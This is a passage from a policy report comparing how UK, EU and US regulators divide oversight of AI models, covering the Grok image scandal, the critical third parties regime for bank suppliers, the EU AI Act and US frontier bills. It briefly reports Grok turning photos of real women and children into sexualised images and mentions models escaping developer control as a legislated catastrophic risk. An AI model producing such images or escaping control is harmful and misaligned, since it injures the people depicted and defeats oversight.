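The table describes ordinary regulation, but a serious incident could involve several steps and several regulators in one day. In October 2026 the government was only beginning to plan its response to serious harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The National Cyber Security Centre, the Institute and the culture department were working on the plans. Until the government decides who takes charge, there may be a command gap.

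### Why the developer is hard to reach

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made the case for duties on developers in February 2024, even though ministers were not ready to legislate. It favoured regulating most AI by use, because the risk depends on where and how people use the system, but it treated highly capable general purpose models as an exception. A flaw in one of these models could cause harm in many sectors at once, and the models did not fit neatly within any single regulator's remit. Regulators also struggled to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train them. Deployers, which did have legal duties, might not be able to identify or reduce the risks.

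The department concluded that the developers of the most capable systems faced "the least clear legal responsibilities", while their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks. It expected every country to need binding rules eventually, but thought that legislating before it understood the risks could lock in the wrong measures. That was a defensible reason to wait in early 2024, but it has become weaker because the Institute has since tested several generations of models.

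Contracts can widen the gap, because a large developer can write terms that make its customers responsible for whatever the model does, and a small business has little power to negotiate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, and that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent the harm. That is usually the developer when the harm comes from bias in a model's training data, but it is the deployer when, for example, a hospital ignores a tool's instructions.

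New duties on developers would still leave gaps in the oversight of deployers. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, found that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the white paper's principles properly. Its examples were recruitment, much of the private sector, and central government's own work on benefits and tax. AWO, a data rights law firm, analysed hypothetical cases for the institute and found that existing law often failed to protect people or give them an effective way to seek redress. The institute's Michael Birtwistle told MPs and peers in October 2025 that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well", according to Computer Weekly.

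Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that HMRC, the tax authority, had tried to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some had returned across the Irish land border, where the data did not record them, and others had never taken their flights. The fault was in the data and how officials used it, so regulating a model's developer would not have prevented the errors.

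### Grok and the edge of the Online Safety Act

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. X let people share the images, so it was clearly a service the Act covers.

Grok was also available through its own app and website. Narayan explained to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act covered services on which users interact with one another, search services and pornography services. A chatbot that only talked to one user at a time and did not search the live internet could fall outside it. Ofcom's powers over the same image from the same model therefore depended on where the user had generated it.

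This was a perimeter gap, and the technology had developed faster than the law. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers introduced the bill that became the Online Safety Act. The gap was visible well before the scandal, because Ofcom explained in November 2024 which chatbots the Act covered.

The ICO had less difficulty with the perimeter because data protection law depends on whether a company uses personal data, not on the type of service it runs. In February it opened its own investigations into both X and xAI. The overlap between two regulators reduced the harm from a gap in one regulator's remit. But the ICO could help only because the images showed real people. It could have done much less about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm.

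By 25 February, ministers had asked Parliament, through the Crime and Policing Bill, for a power to bring more chatbots within the Online Safety Act. Narayan called the gap a "theoretical possibility", since the Act already covered many of the risks from chatbots, but wanted to be able to close it quickly. The request came within two months, much faster than the response to the gap over mini-bonds.

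A power to extend the Act does not close the gap by itself. Ministers have to use it, and Ofcom has to tell companies what they must do and then enforce it. The change would concern chatbots as services and the content they give users, so it would not let Ofcom, for instance, examine a model before release for its ability to help with a cyber attack. The government acted after a scandal had made the gap impossible to ignore, and waiting for a scandal is a poor way to find gaps whose first result could be a disaster.

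### The case for using existing regulators

The argument for the sectoral approach starts with the point that the harm an AI fault causes depends on where the model is used. An invented fact in a poem harms nobody, but one in a prescription could kill someone. The MHRA knows how to judge clinical evidence, and the EHRC understands how a seemingly neutral test can exclude disabled applicants. A central AI regulator would have to hire that expertise or depend on the bodies that already have it. Ofcom alone employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

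Existing law also applies to new products from the day they appear. An employer cannot escape a discrimination claim by showing that it used a language model, and the EHRC can act without waiting for Parliament to define AI. Ofcom began investigating X within days of the first reports about Grok, whereas a new regulator would need a law, staff and rules before it could start its first case.

A single AI regulator would create new boundaries. It would have to agree with the MHRA who checks a diagnostic tool and with Ofcom who deals with a chatbot. If it took over all these jobs, its remit would be even wider than the one that distracted the FSA. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom compared AI to electricity, which governments mostly leave to the regulators of the sectors it affects most. Chakrabarti preferred a comparison with medicines, which need approval before sale. Each comparison fits part of the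 problem. Electricity is a good model for most uses of AI, but AI, unlike electricity, can acquire abilities that its producer failed to predict.

New rules could also reduce the UK's access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The difference between the UK and the EU is fairly small, and the UK has no law on frontier AI, so these figures do not show how much such a law would raise the UK's 7%.

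Several regulators have said that their main obstacle is a lack of resources rather than legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. This suggests that more money would help a lot immediately, although each regulator can speak only about its own remit. When the committee asked Breeze whether anything fell between the three regulators giving evidence, he said nothing "immediately springs to mind", then described chatbots and image generators at the edge of Ofcom's remit. A few minutes later, the hearing established that there was no approval before release.

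The sectoral approach therefore works well for regulating the uses of AI but poorly for regulating the model itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly praises the approach for its adaptability, but suggests that public safety risks from frontier models may need a more centralised one. The two approaches can coexist, since requiring a few developers to test their models would not change the MHRA's work on diagnostic tools.

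### A forum without powers

The main link between the regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set it up in 2020, and the FCA joined the next year. The forum has no legal powers and cannot direct its members. Its members use it to share research, plan joint work and advise businesses whose products concern more than one regulator.

Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom and the ICO talk very regularly and even share an office. Such contact makes an information gap less likely, and it could help regulators agree who should lead on a new problem. Grok is an obvious example, since both regulators were investigating the same images.

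The Forum's membership limits what it can notice. The MHRA, the CQC and the EHRC are not members, so the Forum would not bring together all the relevant regulators for either the hospital or the job application in the example above. The EHRC has worked with the Forum on fairness in AI, but Breeze described this as a one-off project. The AI Security Institute, which knows most about the models, is not a member either, though Narayan said it often speaks to Ofcom.

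The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the Forum was only "a small step". It worried that the Forum lacked robust systems to coordinate regulators' objectives and resolve conflicts between them, according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The ICO might, for example, want a chatbot company to keep less data about its users, while Ofcom wants it to keep more to identify children. The two regulators can discuss this conflict at the Forum, but nobody there can settle it, and the Forum has no equivalent of the PRA's power to block the FCA.

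Like the Forum, the tripartite system's Standing Committee relied on agreement, but it included the Treasury, which could propose new laws. The Forum contains only regulators, who can tell ministers about a perimeter gap or a powers gap but cannot close it.

Someone also has to look for the gaps systematically. A House of Commons committee asked for a regulatory gap analysis in 2023, and the government later agreed to do one. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of AI* urged the next government to prioritise finishing it. In February 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the committee after the election, was still raising the request with Narayan.

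## AI suppliers to banks and the critical third parties regime

Most UK regulators can influence an AI developer only through the organisations that use its models. In finance, however, the Treasury has been able since 2023 to place a supplier under the direct oversight of the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA if enough of the financial system depends on it. By early December 2026 the Treasury had chosen nine suppliers, including the cloud computing businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly builds AI models.

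### Why a shared supplier is a risk

Banks rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and often buy access to AI models through them too. Suppose ten banks each use a fraud-detection service that is down one day in a thousand. If each bank has a different supplier and the failures are independent, all ten will practically never lose the service on the same day. If they share one supplier, they will all lose it together roughly once every three years. Each bank faces the same risk of an outage either way, so it could not tell the difference from its own records. A careful bank might even choose the shared supplier because it is the most reliable.

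Contingency plans can have a similar flaw. If every customer of one cloud company plans to move to the same rival in an emergency, the rival may not have enough capacity for them all. Banks' plans to raise cash by selling assets failed for the same reason in the financial crisis.

AI models can also cause trouble without breaking down. If many investment firms use trading agents built on one model, the agents may respond to the same news by selling the same shares.

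The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) began watching banks' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 it concluded that dependence on a few cloud companies and other suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. This was a perimeter gap, since the suppliers were not financial firms and needed no authorisation.

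### How the Treasury designates a supplier

Section 18 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if it thinks a failure or disruption in the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and the number and types of financial firms that use them. A dangerous AI model does not meet this test unless the financial system relies on it.

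The three regulators normally recommend a company to the Treasury for designation, but the Treasury can act without a recommendation. The company usually has three months to respond, and the Treasury expects to decide within another three. It then makes regulations, which need no debate or vote in Parliament. This process is much quicker than bringing mini-bonds within the FCA's remit, which took years.

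The Treasury designates a whole legal entity as a critical third party, but the oversight covers only its services to the financial sector. The Treasury planned to send each company a letter listing the services the Treasury considered material. The regulators review that list and can recommend ending a designation.

### What the regulators can require

Each of the three regulators can write rules for designated suppliers and order a supplier to do or stop doing something. Unlike the FPC's directions, these orders can apply to a single company and set a deadline. A supplier that follows an order meant to protect financial stability is immune from claims for damages, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. For example, if regulators ordered a cloud company to restore banks' payment systems before a retailer's website, the retailer could not claim damages for the delay.

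The regulators can also demand documents, commission expert reviews, open investigations and enter premises with a warrant. Their rules took effect in January 2025 and apply to each supplier once the Treasury designates it. Suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can require suppliers to assess their own resilience and test how they would cope with particular scenarios.

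If a supplier breaks the rules, a regulator can criticise it publicly or restrict its business with financial firms, but section 18 gives the regulator no power to fine it. A regulator can ban banks from using the supplier only if the ban would not threaten stability. That condition will often be hard to meet, because the Treasury designates companies whose loss could threaten stability. A regulator could more believably threaten to ban new contracts or impose conditions on one service.

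Section 18 requires the three regulators to coordinate, and each must consult the other two before using any of these powers. The PRA and the FCA's general duty to coordinate does not apply where it conflicts with a regulator's own objectives, but the section 18 duty has no such exception. It does not specify which regulator decides if they disagree.

Banks remain responsible for choosing suppliers carefully and planning for a supplier's failure. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) advises them to understand what they depend on, test their response to disruption and check that they can leave a supplier. If designation relieved banks of this work, they would have less reason to be careful with the suppliers that matter most. The FCA stresses that designation is different from authorisation. Banks could otherwise misread designation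 as a sign of quality, as London Capital & Finance's customers misread its authorisation.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Treasury had not designated any critical third parties when the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. The committee said the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public and the financial system to "potential serious harm". It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. If the Treasury delayed, the committee wanted the FPC to use its power to make recommendations.

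The committee published the replies in April. FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label. The Treasury said that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the FCA said it had avoided its traditional methods of rules and guidance because AI was changing so fast. The regulator agreed, however, to share examples of good practice.

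In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed on the Bank's behalf that stress tests were useful and said the Bank was studying AI scenarios for its wider programme of tests. It was also working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank and its foreign counterparts were developing simulations of when AI trading agents might move together and worsen a market shock.

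Breeden also said that a taskforce of authorities and financial firms had published a "shared responsibility model", a baseline for dividing security work between AI suppliers and their financial customers. Another group was studying the risk of relying on a few model developers. This work could help banks negotiate with suppliers and find weaknesses, but it doesn't give regulators power over developers.

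The label "wait and see" was not quite fair to the Bank, which had published principles for managing the risks of banks' models in 2023 and made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. But much of the work described in Breeden's letter was analysis, meetings and voluntary guidance. The Bank and the FCA survey firms' use of AI only every two years. They also talk to firms between surveys, but two years is a long time when developers release important new models every few months. Before the pension fund crisis of 2022, regulators relied on a survey from 2019 and did not see that borrowing had grown since.

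The Treasury's delay was harder to defend. The regulators' rules had been in force since January 2025, and the Treasury itself estimated that a designation took about six months. Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". Lucy Rigby, the minister responsible, replied that she expected to make the first decisions that year.

### Nine suppliers, but no specialist AI developer

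The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered cloud providers in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. These companies supply technology such as investment software, market data and payment systems. The government expects the total to remain small. EU regulators have designated 19 technology suppliers under a similar law, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

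The Treasury has therefore met the committee's request for cloud companies but not for specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Breeden wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if a failure of its services would put financial stability at risk. She also reported the FPC's view that financial firms were not yet using the more advanced forms of AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, though the risk could grow rapidly. If that was still true in December, leaving the developers out was probably correct under the statutory test. But banks could come to depend on a developer between two surveys, and the Treasury would then need another six months to designate it.

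Google, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models as well as running cloud services. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, which announced the July designations, did not specify whether the services covered included any AI models. The regulators can demand information from other companies in a designated supplier's group, so they could question Google's AI developers if this were necessary to oversee its cloud services. They can give orders only to the designated company itself. They might be able to stop Google's cloud company from offering banks a faulty model, but they could not order the model's developers to correct it.

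### The statement on frontier AI and cyber attacks

An AI model can put a bank at risk even if the bank has never bought it. In April 2026, major UK banks held talks with regulators and security agencies after Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. Criminals with a similar model could find such flaws and use them to break into banks' systems.

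On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury published a joint statement on this danger. They wrote that frontier models already had greater cyber capabilities than a skilled practitioner, and worked faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the threat and banks to fix more weaknesses, more quickly. They said banks should also check software from others, including free open-source programs, limit access to their systems and be able to recover quickly. The authorities suggested that banks consider automated defences, since staff may be too slow to stop an attack by AI.

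According to a footnote, the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless interprets it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored the statement and then suffered a serious attack would struggle to persuade its supervisor that it had prepared properly.

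The authorities asked nothing of AI developers, who decide which safeguards a model has and who can use it first. Banks can strengthen their defences, but they cannot make those decisions. Designating a developer as a critical third party would not fully solve this problem, because the regime protects the services that a supplier sells to financial firms and is not designed to control what the supplier's other customers do with a model.

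### What the regime leaves open

| Event | What financial regulators can do |
|---|---|
| A designated cloud company has a long outage | Require tests and recovery plans beforehand, and give the company orders during the outage |
| An AI developer outside the regime has a long outage | Check banks' backup plans, but give the developer no orders |
| The same developer updates its model, which then rejects good loan applicants at many banks | Make each bank correct its lending, but not make the developer correct the model |
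| Trading agents built on one model all sell at once | Set rules for the regulated firms that use the agents |
| Criminals use a model to attack banks | Make banks improve their defences |
| A model that banks also use gives a hospital wrong advice | Nothing about the hospital's use of the model |

In the case of the faulty update, the regulators may have more power than they plan to use. The Treasury can designate a developer only if it thinks a failure or disruption of the developer's services could threaten the financial system. Each regulator can then make rules about the developer's services to financial firms to advance any of its main objectives. For the FCA, these include protecting consumers, so it could probably require the developer to warn banks before changing a model and to help them test the new version. But the regulators have so far described their oversight as limited to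 the resilience of services, which suits a data centre better than a model that keeps running but gives worse answers.

Even a broader approach would cover only finance. Suppose the PRA learned from a designated supplier that a model invented facts more often after an update. It could protect banks, but hospitals might be using the same version. Section 18 requires the PRA to consult the Bank and the FCA, but does not require any of them to alert the medicines regulator. Breeden wrote that the Bank works closely with the AI Security Institute and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, so the warning might still reach the medicines regulator. However, that regulator has no general power to make the developer fix the model.

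## How the EU and the United States divide oversight of AI models

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order the developer of a general purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. The UK has no regulator with this power. National authorities in the EU supervise most of the products that companies build with these models, so they and the AI Office need information and action from each other. The United States has no federal law on frontier models, but its government held back two of them in the summer of 2026. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would assign responsibility for such decisions.

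### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. The AI Office supervises the developers of general purpose models. Each of the 27 member states names "market surveillance authorities", the bodies that check products on sale, to supervise most AI systems.

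The EU's AI Act requires developers of general purpose models to document how they built their models and to tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

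The duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to change, restrict or recall it. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may give the Office some warning.

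National authorities concentrate on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. The company that makes such a system must manage its risks, keep records and let people oversee it. The organisation that uses it has lighter duties.

For banks and insurers, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, but only where the system is directly connected with financial services. The financial supervisor therefore oversees a bank's tool for assessing borrowers but not its recruitment tool, which another authority oversees. National bank supervisors in the euro area must also tell the European Central Bank about anything they find that may matter to its own supervision of banks.

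The high-risk list was written to protect individuals, so it misses some uses that matter more to the financial system. It explicitly excludes fraud detection and does not mention trading. If trading agents built on one model all sold the same shares at once, supervisors would have to rely on financial law.

### When the fault lies in the model

Suppose a Spanish software company builds a loan-assessment tool on an American developer's model. The developer updates the model, and the tool starts rejecting good applicants at banks in several countries. Once the high-risk rules apply, each country's financial supervisor can demand the tool's documentation and order the software company to correct or withdraw the tool.

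The supervisors may then need information about the model. A supervisor has to try to get it without the AI Office's help first. If that fails, the supervisor can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office can force the developer to provide the information. The Office has to answer within 30 days, but it decides what is relevant. A supervisor can also ask the Office to use its other powers, such as testing the model, but the Act does not oblige the Office to agree.

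The AI Office can also get information in other ways. National authorities must work with it when they suspect that a general purpose chatbot, which people could use directly for a high-risk purpose, breaks the rules. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Office about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send it alerts. The Spanish company would probably notice the bad update first, and it could report it to the Office without waiting for a supervisor to do so.

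The Office's power to order a repair is less certain. It can make the developer comply with its duties, such as explaining the model's limits to the software company. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk if testing raises serious concern about systemic risk across the EU. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to people's rights that spreads through many products, so an update that made hundreds of banks discriminate might qualify, but one that only made the model worse at assessing loans probably would not. The Office could still restrict or recall the model, but that would be a drastic response to some bad lending decisions.

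The EU has therefore closed most of the powers gap for dangerous models but only part of it for ordinary faults. In the loan example, each supervisor could deal with the tool in its own country, but it would be unclear who was responsible for getting the model itself fixed.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in 2026, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. It delayed the rules for listed purposes such as recruitment and lending from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies and governments had complained that the technical standards were not ready.

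This delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over models, so the upper level of the system started work well before the lower one. Until December 2027, a financial supervisor has no high-risk duties to enforce against the maker of a loan tool. The procedure for requesting information about a model will also see little use until then, because it exists for investigations of high-risk systems. Many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, so some may need the extra time.

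The amendments also changed how the two levels divide supervision. If the same company develops both the model and the system, the AI Office now generally supervises both. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

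The change makes one body responsible for a developer's own chatbot, where previously the Office and 27 countries might each have claimed authority over it. But it makes supervision depend on who built the product. If Google sells a recruitment tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises it. If a small Spanish company sells a nearly identical tool based on Google's model, a Spanish authority does. Applicants rejected by the two tools would have to complain to different bodies, which might reach different conclusions about the same fault.

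### Six laws and no shared vocabulary

The AI Act is one of several EU digital laws relevant to AI. Another, the Digital Markets Act, restrains the largest "gatekeeper" platforms and created a High-Level Group (HLG) of regulators. The group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* examines how these laws apply to AI and lists six, covering AI, competition, data protection, consumer rights and online platforms.

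Most of the problems they describe are overlaps. Five of the laws can apply to interfaces that manipulate users, such as a chatbot that presents an advertisement as a neutral answer. Three contain separate rights or duties on moving data between services. Laws can also conflict. For example, the Digital Markets Act pushes large platforms to share information, while data protection law requires companies to use as little personal data as they can.

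The paper also points to a possible perimeter gap. The regulators want clarification of how far the Digital Markets Act covers AI services, because an AI feature may count as part of a search engine or as a separate service. More generally, they complain that the laws lack consistent terms and definitions for AI. Neither of two regulators could end up overseeing a chatbot if one concludes that it falls under the other's law and the other reads the definition differently.

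The DMA High-Level Group recommends exploring ways for regulators to cooperate, including on enforcement. It cites the EU's highest court, which ruled in a case between Meta and the German competition authority that regulators must cooperate sincerely when they enforce EU law. Cooperation should help with conflicts that regulators have noticed. It would help less with a problem that each regulator thinks is another's responsibility, and the group's paper does not propose giving anyone the authority to assign such problems.

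### The American mix

American agencies mostly regulate AI through the products and firms they already oversee. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, banking regulators examine the models that banks use, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers. As in the UK, none of them supervises the developers of general purpose models as such.

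The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing to a federal supervisor. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Shortly before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

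In practice the US government went beyond voluntary reviews. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its model Fable 5 after its release. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July the administration let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 broadly. Both companies got their restrictions lifted through informal negotiations.

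The American government can therefore stop a release, which British ministers cannot easily do. But it used an export law, which does not define when a model is too dangerous for Americans to use. Developers could not know in advance what test they had to pass, and the public could not tell who had decided or why. A later administration could stop intervening without changing any law, because no official has a legal duty to keep dangerous models off the market.

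On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

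In the United States, the states set most of the binding rules. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and put its office for frontier AI inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois passed its own bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety plans. Florida has gone further and is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

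Developers prefer one set of rules, so federal bills often include preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Preemption can create an underlap. If it takes effect on the day a federal law passes, but the new federal regulator needs two years to hire staff and write rules, nobody can enforce rules in the meantime.

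### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organizations". It would divide developers into three tiers, with each higher tier having all the duties of the one below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

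| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
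| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety work continuously |

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's full text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts spending on security and evaluation towards these totals. The bill's first threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties for models but none of the bill's.

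If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if one of several specified dangers, such as a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control, could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with fresh findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

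The bill would replace the summer's improvised approach by making the Secretary the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would prevent several agencies from each waiting for another to act, but if the Secretary missed a danger, no other federal official could step in on the same grounds.

The verifiers are a weaker part of the design. Each very large developer would choose its own verifier, which might be lenient in order to keep its clients. American banks have sometimes found a more lenient supervisor in a similar way, by changing their charter. The bill would require the government's auditors to report annually on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. These reports might expose the problem, but verifiers would still have an incentive to be lenient.

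The FRONTIER Act offers plenty of tools but says little about the new office that would use them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill created the office in a single line of the definitions. The Under Secretary would still have had 180 days to write three sets of rules. The UK left a different gap in 2009, when it gave the Bank of England a duty without the tools to carry it out.

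The July bill also barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version drops this restriction and lets stronger state laws stand. They call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and developers would need its approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Private verification organisations would assess the models, and stronger state laws would remain in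 force. The bill had no Republican sponsor.

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer release its model unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger, while the MONITOR Act requires a licence, which keeps the model off the market until the regulator agrees. A licence protects the public better when the regulator has doubts, but it also lets an understaffed office delay every new model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would have the government do more of the oversight itself. Federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

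CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of its research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Neither the EU's AI Office nor any British regulator has explicit power to set the pace of AI development.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. The Secretary's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If developers keep releasing important models every few months, several generations would appear before the evaluators were in place. In November the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. This is the only bipartisan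 bill of the three, but it has the support of just one Republican and is far from having a majority.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of such a rule depends on how many staff CAISI has. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided that the government can hire enough people who know how to test these models.

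### A FINRA for AI

All three bills put a government department in charge. Another proposal would give much of the work to a private body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, who have to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Until the FSA took over, industry regulators of roughly this kind oversaw the UK's investment firms.

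The idea quickly gained powerful supporters. Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, proposed a version in April 2026. Google published its own in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

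At the end of July, that plan was with the White House chief of staff. By early December, Congress had not created such a body, and none of the three main bills was centred on one. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts take only one element from the plan, the use of private organisations to assess developers.

In Thomas's design, every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body. If the federal supervisor saw a new danger, it could ask the body to write a rule by a deadline. Technical staff, some on loan from developers, would draft the rule, and the board would vote on it. The rule would take effect only if the supervisor approved it. If the body missed the deadline or produced a poor rule, the supervisor could write its own. Thomas expects this threat to keep the body working, since companies would rather draft their own rules than have the supervisor write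 them.

The body's staff would also examine developers and test models, including those that a company uses only internally. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Both the body and the supervisor could enforce the rules, which might tempt each to leave difficult cases to the other. Thomas proposes making the body responsible for enforcement by giving it a legal duty to enforce the rules and letting the supervisor punish it for neglecting that duty.

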